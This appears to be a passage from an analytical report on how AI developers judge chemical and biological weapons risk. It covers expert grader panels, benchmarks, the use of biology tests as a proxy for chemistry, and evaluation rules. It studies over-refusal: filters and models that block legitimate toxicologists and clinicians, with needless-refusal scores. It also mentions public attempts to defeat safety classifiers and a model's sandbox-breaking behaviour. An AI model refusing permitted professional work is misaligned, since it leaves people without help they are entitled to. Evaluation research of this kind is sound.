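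Technical graders needed a finished or nearly finished PhD in the relevant science, or specific expertise in such weapons. For radiological and nuclear plans, decades of technical work at a reactor also counted. Operational graders judged whether someone could carry out the non-scientific parts of a plan without the authorities stopping them. They needed advanced research training in terrorism or organised crime, substantial publications on it, or long experience (typically ten years or more) in related military, intelligence or police work. The study lists 46 technical and 32 operational places, but 67 people filled these 78 places because the radiological and nuclear experts were largely the same people.

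Anthropic describes its experts more briefly. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, it mentions a panel of specialists in chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity. The firm Frontier Design Group ran a separate exercise that paired five biologists with people skilled in using AI models. In an earlier trial, people with and without a Claude model spent up to two days writing a plan. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes the graders only as biodefence experts.

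| Evaluation | Experts | Fields and qualifications | Who engaged them | Chemists or clinicians | Not given in the main text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, expert ratings of Mythos 5.1 | Three chemists and a group of biologists | Chemical and biological defence, virology, biosecurity | Anthropic, from inside and outside the company | Chemists; no clinicians mentioned | Number of biologists; degrees and employers |
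| Anthropic, planning exercise with Mythos 5.1 | Five biologists, plus independent graders | PhD-level microbiology and plant pathology | Frontier Design Group | Neither mentioned | Number and fields of the graders |
| Anthropic, trial of Claude 4 models | A group of graders | Biodefence | Anthropic | Neither mentioned | Number, qualifications and employers |
| Gupta and colleagues, Amazon study | 67, including 12 chemical and 12 biological experts | PhD-level science or weapons expertise; terrorism research or security work | Amazon and Nemesys Insights | Chemists; no clinical category | Individual employers; any clinical training |

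OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also tie their releases to risk thresholds, but Gupta and colleagues note that developers apply such thresholds in very different ways. The number of experts a developer needs depends partly on the question. Going by the group sizes in Amazon's study, participants produced about 700 plans, and each plan received four to six reviews. That makes at least 2,800 reviews, or about 40 for each of the 67 experts. For CB-2, which concerns world-leading specialists, there may not be that many suitable people.

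The two companies also used their experts differently. Amazon's graders did not know which plans came from people who had access to a model. Two technical and two operational experts scored each plan, and another expert joined if their scores were far apart. Anthropic's experts developed a scenario with the model and then rated both the scenario and the model's help, so they knew what they were rating and were partly judging their own work. An expert who asks good questions may credit the model with an answer that a less knowledgeable user would not have obtained.

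Even with Amazon's larger panel, some results are hard to interpret. The technical experts rated the model's instruction expert-level in 69% of the chemical cases but only 19% of the biological ones. The model may have been better at chemistry, or the 12 chemical experts may have been more generous than the 12 biological ones. Each group graded only its own field, so we can't tell from the percentages which explanation is right. It would have helped to have both groups grade a few answers that both could judge, such as those on toxins.

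### How Anthropic judged Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic already treats Mythos 5.1 as having CB-1 capabilities, so the experts mattered mainly for the CB-2 decision. They rated the model's help from 0 to 4. A 0 means it provides nothing useful beyond textbooks and a simple web search, a 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time, a 3 means it is comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 means it provides rare insights that few experts could.

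Two of the three chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert. The third found it a very weak assistant and gave it 0. The biologists' median rating was 2, and those who had also tested the earlier Mythos 5 rated the new model as equal to it or worse. No expert placed any model at the level of a world-leading specialist.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not reach CB-2 and gave four main reasons:

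- The model recombined published ideas but rarely produced a new one, and it tended to return to the same design whatever the user asked.
- It accepted the user's framing instead of challenging it, and presented optimistic plans until someone objected. It also overlooked how errors add up over a long project.
- It almost never invented a reference, but sometimes misreported what a real paper had found.
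- It gave estimates without saying how uncertain they were, and drew up plans that ignored stated limits on space or staff.

An outside review of the published evidence also concluded that the model probably falls short of CB-2, but criticised how much the decision depended on a small number of people. It estimated that fewer than ten experts might have taken part, with only three assessing chemical weapons. The system card confirms the number of chemists, but Anthropic does not state how many biologists gave ratings, so the total is uncertain. Fewer than ten is plausible for the rating panel alone. Including the five biologists in the planning exercise, who worked on a different task, would probably bring the total to ten or more.

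The experts' opinions mattered so much because the automated tests were not conclusive. For one test, Dyno Therapeutics, a gene-therapy company, supplied unpublished RNA sequences and asked for predictions and new designs. Since 2018 it had given the same task to 57 of the leading US specialists in machine learning for biology. The model's average results beat at least three-quarters of theirs, and in one of its eight attempts its predictions beat the best person's. Anthropic regards such tests as necessary but not sufficient. A high score could raise concern about CB-2, but deciding whether the model had reached it required human judgement.

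That judgement could be wrong in either direction. For most of the human testing, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model that it had trained to help with every request. It suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse in that version, and says this modestly lowers its confidence. Anthropic also thinks that even scientists with long experience of using a model find it hard to get the most out of one. The chemist who gave a 0 may have found a real weakness, or may have used the model less skilfully than the other two.

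The scale has another weakness at its upper end. If only a few people in the world could supply an insight, an ordinary specialist may mistake it for speculation or an error when a model produces it. The absence of any 4s is much better evidence if some of the raters were among those few people, and Anthropic does not say whether they were.

The planning exercise points somewhat the other way. Five teams had 16 hours to devise a way to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered disease. Two teams included plant pathologists and the other three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell which proposals came from specialist teams. The best generalist team also beat one specialist team on every measure. Frontier Design Group and Anthropic concluded that, on this task, the model had largely made up for the generalists' lack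 of expertise.

Five teams are too few to show convincingly that the model closed the gap. Even if the two specialist teams had come first and second, chance alone would produce that result one time in ten, because five teams can form ten different pairs. The exercise could hardly have shown a reliable difference in the rankings, so the lack of one is weak evidence.

Anthropic had already found the decision difficult for Mythos 5, released in June 2026, calling it "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic gave both Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 stronger biological safeguards than weaker models such as Opus 5, so a mistaken CB-2 decision would do less harm than if the decision alone determined the safeguards.

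In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 again reported CB-1 but not CB-2, partly because the model shared several of Mythos 5.1's weaknesses. The planning exercise was larger for Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November. The passages of its system card that thezvi quotes mention two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that people would have needed 15 working days to reproduce the proposals without the model, compared with 8.4 days for proposals made with Opus 5.5. But no proposal so far had scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

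thezvi doubted that this method would give advance warning of a model that had overcome these failings. The doubt is reasonable, since the 15 days are a guess by graders who did not watch anyone do the work unaided. A team that tried the same task without the model would provide a better comparison.

### Who checks the developer's conclusion

Outsiders contributed a good deal to the testing of Mythos 5.1. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that helped build the VCT, developed virology tasks with Deloitte and Signature Science. Dyno graded answers to its own test, and Frontier Design Group ran the planning exercise. But Anthropic combined the evidence and made the CB-2 decision itself. A complaint in the outside review was that no third party had assessed the model's chemical and biological capabilities as a whole or checked the claims behind the decision.

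Anthropic allows closer outside scrutiny of another risk. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, tested whether Claude Opus 5.5 could greatly speed up AI research. METR had access to the model for ten working days, set it five tasks and wrote its own summary. However, Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved it, and METR did not set out to check whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policy.

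The names of outside testers can therefore mislead readers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) names Frontier Design and METR among the external evaluators, but METR's agreement covered AI research, not weapons. For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR, but doesn't specify which of them tested for chemical or biological misuse. Readers need to know what each evaluator did to tell whether anyone independent checked the CB-2 decision.

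SecureBio has shown one way to do such a check in its published outside assessment of one of Anthropic's risk reports, which cover all of the company's models together. The assessment describes how a reviewer can see the non-public data behind a decision, get answers to follow-up questions, and then publish a conclusion without releasing dangerous details. The outside review of Mythos 5.1 recommended similar assessments for every major release.

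A review of a risk report does not automatically cover the next model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, covers models and actions up to 15 July. Anthropic then released Mythos 5.1 in September, and had also released Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 by early November. New models can arrive faster than outsiders can finish a thorough review.

SecureBio is well placed to assess these reports because it knows the tests in detail and built some of them. But its role in building them means it is not fully independent, and the people who designed a test may be slow to notice if it measures the wrong thing. Anthropic has said it plans to retire one SecureBio test because it increasingly doubts that the results reflect what would work in a laboratory. A reviewer who had no part in the tests might raise such doubts sooner, but would first have to learn more about them.

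Public access to Claude Fable was interrupted and later restored. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says the episode exposed how little infrastructure exists to make such decisions deliberately and explain them. SecureBio expects the problem to be worse in biology, where dangerous capabilities are harder to observe and measure than in computer security. The organisation would benefit if developers and governments paid for more outside assessment, but the Mythos 5.1 decision supports its point, because the published evidence allowed outsiders to agree with Anthropic's conclusion but not to verify it.

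Government institutes could do some of this work. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that it had benefited greatly from testing with the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its reason was that governments know more about the plans and intentions of possible attackers. A useful assessment also requires knowing whether a described experiment would work.

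### What developers should disclose about graders

The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* concerns how well a developer reports a test, not the quality of the test itself. It covers both automated and expert-graded tests. Its designers, from METR, SecureBio, Stanford University and the research organisation GovAI, consulted 23 experts from government, universities, campaign groups and AI companies.

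When people grade the answers, STREAM asks the developer to describe who they are, how they graded and how far they agreed. If an AI model does the grading, the developer should name it and say whether anyone compared its grades with those of people or other models. For an expert baseline, the developer should say who the experts were, how it recruited them, and how their conditions differed from the tested model's. STREAM also asks the developer to describe any notable disagreement about the results, the time allowed to interpret them, and what evidence would have changed the conclusion.

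Some of this information could help an attacker, so STREAM recommends leaving dangerous details out of the public report, giving them to an independent body such as a government institute, and publishing a statement from that body. Readers then do not have to rely on the developer's word alone. Basic facts about the experts, such as how many there were and what they had studied, probably do not need to be withheld, though a developer might withhold their names for their safety.

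The standard's formal criteria do not cover expert red teaming, but they are useful for assessing what the Mythos 5.1 card provides. Anthropic prints the full rating scale and a chart of individual ratings, and it reports that one chemist disagreed. It gives no measure of agreement, although with three chemists this would mean very little. The clearest omission is that Anthropic does not say what pattern of expert ratings would have meant CB-2, although it set benchmarks in advance for its automated tests.

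Anthropic disclosed that it had updated the software that runs the VCT. With the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. With the new version, Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the differences meaningful, but a reader who compared an old score with a new one could easily be misled about which model knew more virology.

Gupta and colleagues cite STREAM for the finding that no model report satisfied its criteria. The finding covers reports from 2025 or earlier, and a report that fell short could have missed one item or nearly all of them. An audit of current system cards would be more useful if it scored each item separately. Details of the graders' qualifications, for example, probably matter more than a developer's predictions about its next model.

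### How many experts are enough

Suppose an evaluation has a serious flaw, such as a dangerous answer that the testers rated as harmless, and each expert who reviews it has a 30% chance of seeing the flaw. If the experts work independently, the chance that all of them miss it is:

chance that everyone misses it = 0.7ⁿ

Here *n* is the number of experts. On these assumptions, a developer who moves from three experts to ten cuts the chance that they all miss the flaw from 34% to 3%.

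But experts are seldom independent. If they all had the same training and it left out the relevant subject, none of them will see the flaw, and a hundred would do no better than three. A more realistic case lies in between. Suppose that half of all serious flaws fall outside the experts' shared training, where they see nothing, and that each expert sees 60% of the rest. Each still has a 30% chance overall, but the results are very different:

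| Panel | Chance that everyone misses the flaw |
|---|---|
| Three independent experts | 34% |
| Ten independent experts | 3% |
| Three experts with the same gap in their training | 53% |
| Four experts with the same gap | 51% |
| Ten experts with the same gap | 50% |
| Three experts with the same gap and one from another field | 37% |

The last row assumes that the newcomer sees 30% of flaws of every kind. A fourth colleague from the same field lowers the chance of a miss by about two percentage points, while the newcomer lowers it by 16. The percentages are invented, but whenever specialists share a large gap in knowledge, adding more of them after the first few makes little difference.

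The same problem can affect whole organisations. SecureBio supplies tests to Anthropic, reviewed one of its risk reports and helped to write STREAM, as did METR. Frontier Design has worked with Nemesys Insights, Amazon's partner, on descriptions of possible threats. Such cooperation is natural in a small field and probably improves each evaluation, but two companies may reach similar conclusions because the people involved learned to think about the danger in the same way.

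The calculation assumes that a flaw is caught if even one expert sees it. In Salisbury, the concerns of the police officer trained in chemical incidents did not get the emphasis they might have. A developer that follows the majority of its experts could lose a warning in the same way. If at least two of three independent experts must see the flaw, the chance of missing it rises from 34% to 78%. If six of ten must see it, the chance is 95%. Under majority rule, a larger panel does worse than a small one because a minority who noticed the flaw would find it harder to win the vote.

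Acting on every objection also leads to false alarms. If each expert has a 5% chance of objecting to a harmless model, at least one of three will object 14% of the time, and at least one of ten 40% of the time. It makes sense to investigate a lone objection before accepting it or averaging it with the other ratings. For Mythos 5.1, two chemists gave a 3 and one gave a 0, which average to 2, a score none of them gave. Anthropic could have asked another chemist to repeat the sessions of the one who gave the 0, to find out whether the model or the way it was used explained the score.

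### Which other professions belong on the team

People with experience of terrorism and organised crime are the most common addition to the scientists. In *Sandpaper Socks*, a talk about her work as an adviser at Frontier Design, Shoemaker argues that a real attack requires more than good scientific answers. A group also has to organise itself and avoid arrest, and practical difficulties may lead it to reject the option a chemist considers most effective. Her firm therefore puts counter-terrorism specialists and scientists in the same team, so that each can react to the other's ideas. It has also invited science-fiction novelists and people from the film industry, to think of threats beyond those that experts have discussed for decades.

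Frontier Design sells such evaluations, and confidentiality limited Shoemaker to hypothetical examples, so her talk offers little evidence for its argument. Amazon's study offers some. The technical experts found that the model did not significantly improve the chemical plans, but the operational experts found a significant improvement when participants used the model to revise a plan they had already written. That improvement did not meet the study's definition of material uplift, which only the radiological results met, but a panel made up only of chemists would have reported no effect on the chemical plans. Amazon then added safeguards and reported that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds.

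Nobody can check the operational experts' estimates, because nobody carried out the plans. The experts may correctly judge how the police would respond and still be wrong about how an unusual attacker would behave. Before 1994, few specialists expected a religious group such as Aum Shinrikyo to use sarin.

None of the four evaluations in the first table tested what clinicians and toxicologists contribute, so the argument for including them is based on what they know. Amazon's graders had to estimate how likely a plan was to cause mass casualties. That depends partly on how soon doctors would recognise the poisoning or infection and how well they could treat it, which a synthetic chemist does not normally learn. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 found doses that turned out to be guesses. Because medical toxicologists work with doses and their effects every day, they might catch such errors sooner,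 or notice when a figure that looked like a guess was right.

Clinicians could also reduce false alarms. Emergency doctors, poison centre staff and pharmacists ask about poisons for ordinary reasons, and they can tell an evaluator which worrying questions are routine in a hospital. A virologist may not know what a toxicologist needs to look up at work. But a clinician's overall rating of a technical plan should carry little weight, because doctors usually cannot judge a production method. Medical toxicologists are also scarce, and hospitals need them.

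A developer could reasonably reply that a few well-chosen specialists are enough. CB-2 compares a model with the best people in a narrow field, and somebody outside the field cannot tell whether the model matches them. In the crop exercise, the plant pathologists noticed that two parts of a plan conflicted, which the model had not flagged. A larger group of generalists might never have found the conflict. Anthropic also asked its own science fellows to test Mythos 5.1, and they reported that they needed their subject knowledge to get useful answers. Somebody without that knowledge might have rated the model harmless because they did not know what to ask.

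Small panels also have practical advantages. Each additional tester is another person who sees the worst answers a model gives without safeguards, so a company has reason to limit the number. Experts are expensive, and Gupta and colleagues list the cost of human graders among their study's limitations. They suggest that AI models could produce first scores for people to check, though a grader who sees the model's score may be reluctant to change it.

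The argument for a small panel is stronger for a narrow scientific question than for the decision as a whole. Two or three people who have done the work can judge whether a step in a protocol is correct, but judging whether a model makes a catastrophe more likely also involves medicine, policing and the behaviour of violent groups. Amazon's division of work allows for this, because technical experts score the science, operational experts score the rest, and both estimate the chance that the whole plan would succeed. A toxicologist could join on the same terms and score only the claims about doses, symptoms and treatment.

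## Test content: how much covers chemistry and how much biology

A chemist on an evaluation team can judge only the chemistry that the tests cover. Developers have put much more work into biological tests than into chemical ones, and some treat a model's biological ability as a guide to its chemical ability.

### The tests in system cards

The imbalance towards biology was clearest in 2025. That May, Anthropic reported about ten kinds of test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk in Claude Opus 4. Eight were biological, including virology questions, computational biology tasks and a general biology benchmark. The other two were rounds of expert red teaming. None was specifically about chemistry, and the scenarios behind them concentrated on biological risks. Biology is also the only one of the four fields with its own heading in the contents list of Anthropic's *Claude 4.1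 System Card*, from August 2025.

Anthropic's more recent thresholds, CB-1 and CB-2, cover chemical and biological weapons together. In July 2026 Anthropic gave a single verdict on both fields for Claude Opus 5, which it treats as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. Much of the evidence behind such verdicts is still biological. For Claude Mythos 5.1, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), SecureBio's virology tasks, Dyno's RNA task and the crop-disease exercise were all biological. The expert ratings covered chemistry too, but only three chemists took part. MCNAIR's outside review, *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, identifies a task in designing RNA sequences as the newest automated test for CB-2, as far as its reviewers knew. A model could do very well on that task and still be weak at chemistry, or the reverse.

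Amazon's study is an exception, since separate groups of experts graded the chemical and biological plans.

### Public benchmarks

Benchmarks outside the system cards differ in field and in what they measure. Some test recall of facts, some test reasoning, and some test whether a model refuses a harmful request. A few test practical problem-solving, such as working out why an experiment failed. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, an online commentary on AI and chemical weapons, lists four benchmarks that cover chemistry: WMDP, ChemBench, ChemSafetyBench and SoSBench. MaCBench and FORTRESS also cover some chemistry. The best-known biology benchmarks are the VCT and LAB-Bench.

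| Benchmark | Field | Mainly measures | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP (2024) | Both, and computer security | Recall | 1,273 questions on biology and 408 on chemistry |
| LAB-Bench (2024) | Biology | Practical problem-solving | Papers, figures, laboratory procedures and genetic sequences |
| VCT (2025) | Biology | Practical problem-solving | 322 questions on problems in virology laboratories |
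| ChemBench (2025) | Chemistry | Recall and reasoning | More than 2,700 questions on general chemistry |
| MaCBench (2025) | Chemistry and materials | Practical problem-solving | Pictures of equipment, measurements and results |
| ChemSafetyBench | Chemistry | Recall and refusal | More than 30,000 prompts on properties, legality and production |
| SoSBench (2025) | Both, and four other fields | Refusal | 3,000 prompts based on regulations |
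| FORTRESS (2025) | Weapons, terrorism and crime | Refusal | 500 harmful prompts, each with a harmless counterpart |

WMDP has about three biology questions for each chemistry question. It is now mostly of historical interest, because evaluators can't use it to tell current models apart. GPT-4, a model from 2023, already scored about 65% on the chemical part, above the 43.3% expert baseline that *Mind the Chemical Gap* cites.

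The VCT is harder, and Anthropic still reports scores on it, although its recent models score more than twice the virologists' average. Neither ChemBench nor MaCBench provides an equivalent figure for chemical misuse. In ChemBench's 2025 results, the best models outscored the best chemists tested, but most of the questions could appear in a university exam. A high score shows that a model knows a lot of chemistry, as many thousands of graduates do.

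MaCBench is closer to the VCT in spirit. It found that the models of the time recognised laboratory equipment well but were poor at reasoning through several steps. It was designed to test how useful the models were for research, not whether somebody could misuse them, so it set no level of performance that should worry a developer.

*Mind the Chemical Gap* objects instead that none of the chemical benchmarks it lists tests whether a model can help an analyst recognise a weapons programme in public records. They test whether a model knows dangerous chemistry, can reason about it or refuses to discuss it. The commentary proposes a benchmark that mixes documented cases with innocent ones that look similar, and counts false alarms as well as misses. A good test for doctors or evaluators would use a similar mix. The difficulty is that few chemical weapons programmes have been confirmed, and a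 model's training data may already cover all of them. The commentary expresses only moderate confidence that such a benchmark is the right remedy, and less that it would help analysts in practice.

### How biology came to stand for both

A developer with little time has good reason to test for biological threats before chemical ones, mainly because a pathogen can multiply. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection and more than 2,000 in total. A chemical does not reproduce, so the quantity released limits the number of people it can harm. The worst biological attack could therefore harm far more people than the worst chemical one.

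Definitions of catastrophe reinforce the focus on biology. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, experts estimated the risk of an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people. The sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14. If evaluators consider only events that kill more than 100,000, almost no past chemical attack would count.

Biology also got officials' attention early. Hersman and Nelson (2026), in *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap*, recount how Rocco Casagrande, a former UN weapons inspector, took a dozen test tubes to a briefing with White House officials in 2023. He said the tubes held ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled properly, and that a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The demonstration made the danger easy to imagine, but it could not show whether a novice could assemble the ingredients.

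Once biology had priority, researchers built more tests for it, and developers could use those sooner than they could commission new chemistry tests. In May 2025 the research organisation RAND compared 27 models on eight benchmarks of biological knowledge. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, puts biological and chemical capability into one category. According to *Mind the Chemical Gap*, OpenAI uses biological evaluations to decide whether a model has reached the category's thresholds.

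This shortcut is sometimes harmless, because a model reaches a combined threshold such as CB-1 if it gives enough help with either kind of weapon. If biological tests show that it does, the safeguards are triggered and a chemical test would not change the decision. But if the biological results are reassuring, the model could still pose a chemical danger. Separate chemical tests therefore matter less for a model that its developer already treats as having CB-1 capabilities than they do for CB-2, which Anthropic has concluded that its models do not reach.

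### The case for separate chemical tests

Hersman, who formerly led the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Nelson, a biosecurity specialist, argue that pandemic viruses are not an adequate proxy for other threats, because chemical weapons, explosives and non-contagious biological agents all involve different technical steps. They want separate tests for each. They also object that evaluators concentrate on a lone attacker with a virus and pay too little attention to states and organised groups. They write that some companies publish tests of whether a model could help cause a pandemic but give no details about chemical or explosive attacks.

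Their argument about technical steps is convincing. Knowing how to keep cells alive does little to help a virologist judge a chemical reaction, and the virologists who took the VCT struggled even with questions from their own sub-fields. If human expertise is that narrow, evaluators need evidence before assuming that a model's ability in one field extends to the other.

Hersman and Nelson also argue that someone who explores a chemical attack today may be rehearsing for a biological one, but this argument has less support. Aum Shinrikyo released anthrax in Kameido in 1993, a year before it released sarin in Matsumoto. The group's history shows that the same people may pursue both kinds of weapon, but it doesn't suggest that chemical work usually comes first.

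Chemistry also needs tests with a different structure. Evaluators can organise many biological questions around a particular pathogen or toxin, but a chemical hazard depends heavily on the quantity and form of the substance, how people are exposed to it and the purpose of the work. Chlorine disinfects drinking water, but a large accidental release from a railway tank can kill people nearby. A test that asked a model about 500 dangerous chemicals would therefore mainly measure recall of the safety literature. Evaluators would learn more by testing capabilities, such as whether the model can find the fault in a failed procedure or predict what changes when a process is scaled up. They can do this with harmless substances, much as the Boston trial used a harmless virus.

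This contrast is limited, because biologists can also design things that appear on no list, and the two fields share many instruments and methods. Reading a measurement or recognising an experiment that looks wrong is similar in both. Chemists could therefore reuse much of biologists' software and many of their grading methods, but they would need to write their own questions.

Amazon's study provides the best numerical evidence against relying on biology results alone. Technical experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level far more often in chemistry than in biology, so a developer who had looked only at the biology figure would have badly underestimated the chemistry one. If part of the gap reflects differences in how generously the two subjects were graded, that is also a reason to measure both.

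### What the OPCW's working group found

*Mind the Chemical Gap* also credits the OPCW with the objection to biological proxies. It describes a report by the organisation's advisers as the first treaty-level acknowledgement that combining the two fields has drawbacks. But neither the summary nor the detailed findings of that report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), contain this conclusion. *Mind the Chemical Gap* supports its reading by citing what it calls independent commentary on the report, but that source dates from November 2025, four months before the report came out in March 2026.

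The nearest passage concerns software that helps chemists plan how to make a compound. The working group considered a proposal to test biological design tools for dangerous capabilities before release, and suggested that a similar approach might suit chemical tools. This is compatible with Hersman and Nelson's view, because a developer can use the same kind of test in both fields without using the score from one to judge the other.

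The group had 15 members from 14 countries, drawn from the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, universities and industry. It heard 26 presentations in 2025. Eight of its 16 recommendations concern the OPCW's own tools, staff and training, including software to process the declarations governments submit. Misuse was a smaller part of its work, and the group relied on published studies and expert briefings instead of running its own tests.

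On misuse, the group writes that making highly toxic chemicals has historically required extensive tacit knowledge, ingredients, specialised equipment and suppliers. It thinks AI can reduce the expertise and time needed for planning, and that automated laboratories may reduce the need for practical skill. It also cites a study by Urbina and colleagues, which showed how easily researchers could redirect a useful tool. Their drug-discovery software generated tens of thousands of molecules that it predicted to be very toxic. The researchers did not make the molecules, so the study provides little evidence about the later obstacles.

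OPCW advisers also count accidents as misuse. A well-meaning user may know too little chemistry to see that a model's answer is wrong, or may trust an automated result too much. A model that refuses every request from an attacker could still hurt someone by confidently giving a student bad safety advice. Evaluators who test only for refusals would miss this problem.

The same technology could help defenders. Little public information exists on the nerve agents that the treaty's members added to Schedule 1 in 2020, partly because of secrecy. The group hopes that AI could predict some of the agents' properties, which would help inspectors choose better protective and detection equipment. Somebody with real measurements would still have to check the predictions.

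### Whether AI adds much to chemical risk

A sceptic could accept that chemistry needs its own tests but still consider them a low priority, arguing that AI adds little to chemical risk because materials and skill are still the obstacle. On this view, it is already easy to find out that a substance is poisonous, and a chatbot can't supply ingredients or manual skill. The working group's account of the historical barriers supports this argument. The Boston results do too, since few novices completed the core tasks with or without AI, though that trial was about biology.

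The argument is weaker than it looks, because a persistent obstacle limits the total risk without necessarily limiting AI's contribution to it. Suppose that an attempt succeeds only if the people involved have a workable plan, the materials and the skill, and that these are independent:

chance of success = chance of a workable plan × chance of obtaining materials × chance of sufficient skill

If the three chances are 20%, 5% and 10%, the chance of success is 0.1%. If AI raises the first to 40%, it doubles to 0.2%, even though materials and skill are no easier to get. These figures are invented, and a doubled risk may still be small.

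The sceptic can reasonably reply that the three chances are probably not independent. People who can obtain the materials and handle them safely tend to be trained chemists, who could have written a plan themselves. AI would then mostly help people who would fail at a later step anyway. Evaluators could examine this by testing people with different levels of training and recording where each person gets stuck, not only whether they finish.

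The working group replies that the skill barrier itself may fall as laboratories become more automated. In a "self-driving laboratory", software chooses the next experiment and robots carry it out. The group acknowledges that automated laboratories are still most common in advanced research, and according to one review it cites, the safety concerns are manageable if operators prepare for them. A company that runs experiments for customers can also check who they are and what they want, which gives more people a chance to notice a suspicious request. Automation is therefore a reason to repeat the tests regularly, though it doesn't show that the barrier has already fallen.

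There is little direct evidence for chemistry. In Amazon's study, the technical experts saw no significant improvement in the chemical plans, which fits the sceptic's view, but the operational experts did. Nobody tried to carry out the plans, so the study can't show whether the need for materials and skill would have stopped the participants.

### Refusals of legitimate users

The working group recommends that the OPCW draw up a list of signs that somebody is misusing AI, with help from its member states. Its suggestions include unusual patterns of queries, and work on toxic chemicals "without legitimate context". Context is hard to judge because a poison-centre pharmacist, a water inspector and an attacker may all ask how a chemical harms the body, and software has little information about why they are asking.

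Many tests of refusal don't measure how often a model refuses harmless prompts. If every prompt in a benchmark is harmful, a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. FORTRESS, from the company Scale AI, avoids this by pairing each harmful prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. It scores a model out of 100 for the risk in its answers and for refusing harmless prompts, and lower is better for both. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 14 for risk and 22 for needless refusals, while OpenAI's o1 scored about 22 and 5. Both models are now old, but the results show that a developer can make a model more cautious in a way that makes it less useful to ordinary users. The scores also combine prompts about weapons with prompts about terrorism and crime, so they don't show how often either model refused chemists' questions in particular.

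In early 2025 Anthropic described classifiers, separate programs that check requests and replies and can block them. It invited the public to try to defeat a version focused on chemical weapons, so chemistry has not always come second to biology in the testing of safeguards. The classifiers raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. Attackers are so rare that even a small error rate mostly affects other people. If 100 of a million conversations came from people who intend harm, and the classifiers blocked 95 of these and 0.38% of the rest, about 3,800 of the blocked conversations, or nearly 98%, would be legitimate.

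Scientists and public-health workers would probably be blocked more often than other users, because their ordinary questions look more like dangerous ones than requests for recipes or holiday plans do. This is hard to see in the overall block rate. If toxicologists make up one user in 10,000, a filter could block half of their questions and barely change that rate.

Anthropic's later decisions suggest the problem was real. In September 2025 it said it had cut false alarms tenfold since it first described the classifiers, but it still had to loosen the biology safeguards on Claude Fable 5 in August 2026. The 85% cut in blocks doesn't by itself show how many of the requests that now get through are harmless, or whether the filter should still stop some of them.

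The company kept its restrictions on dual-use toxicology as part of its biology safeguards. Toxicologists study chemical poisons as well as biological toxins, and many treat patients. A biology filter can therefore affect people who work mostly with chemicals, and a developer that tests it only on biologists' questions may not notice.

The two errors also differ greatly in the harm they can cause. A researcher whose request is refused may lose an afternoon's work. A hospital pharmacist who is refused can turn to a poison centre or published guidance such as CHEMM's, but even a short delay could matter in an emergency. A filter that lets through a dangerous answer could contribute to many deaths, although this is much less likely. Developers can reasonably accept many false alarms to prevent one serious miss, but they need to know how many they are accepting and who is affected.

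Staff at poison centres and public-health laboratories could write down the questions they ask in an ordinary week, remove anything that identifies a patient, and let an AI developer run those questions through its filter alongside harmful ones. By separating the results for chemistry and biology, the developer could see whether the filter refused one profession far more often than another.

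## Rules and access: who may evaluate and what they may know

Until recently, developers chose their evaluators freely. Since 2025, the European Union, California and Illinois have adopted rules on who may test or audit AI models, and six companies have signed a voluntary agreement with the US president. None of the new rules requires a developer to ask a poison-centre pharmacist which questions are routine in a hospital. Much older laws on state secrets and exports limit what evaluators may see and whom they may tell.

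### Who counts as qualified

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, has the most detailed requirements. Companies sign it voluntarily, as one way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter* deals with the most severe risks. According to the European Commission, it concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed there would be 5 to 15 of them.

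Under the code, an evaluation team must have both technical skill and knowledge of the risk it is testing. Suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD or equivalent research experience, development of a peer-reviewed or widely used evaluation method, or three years' work in a directly relevant field. Companies must also bring in independent external evaluators with significant expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and secure ways of handling information.

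The code treats chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks and accidents as one risk. A virologist and a reactor engineer therefore both have relevant expertise, though neither may be able to tell whether a described chemical reaction would work. A developer that took the code's request for a "multi-disciplinary understanding" seriously would hire people from each field, but the code doesn't require this.

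A company can also do without external evaluators if the new model is no more dangerous than one that has already passed a full assessment, or if it searched early for qualified people and failed to appoint any. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty. Few toxicologists are likely to have experience testing AI models, so a strict reading of the requirements could exclude people with the knowledge needed for an evaluation.

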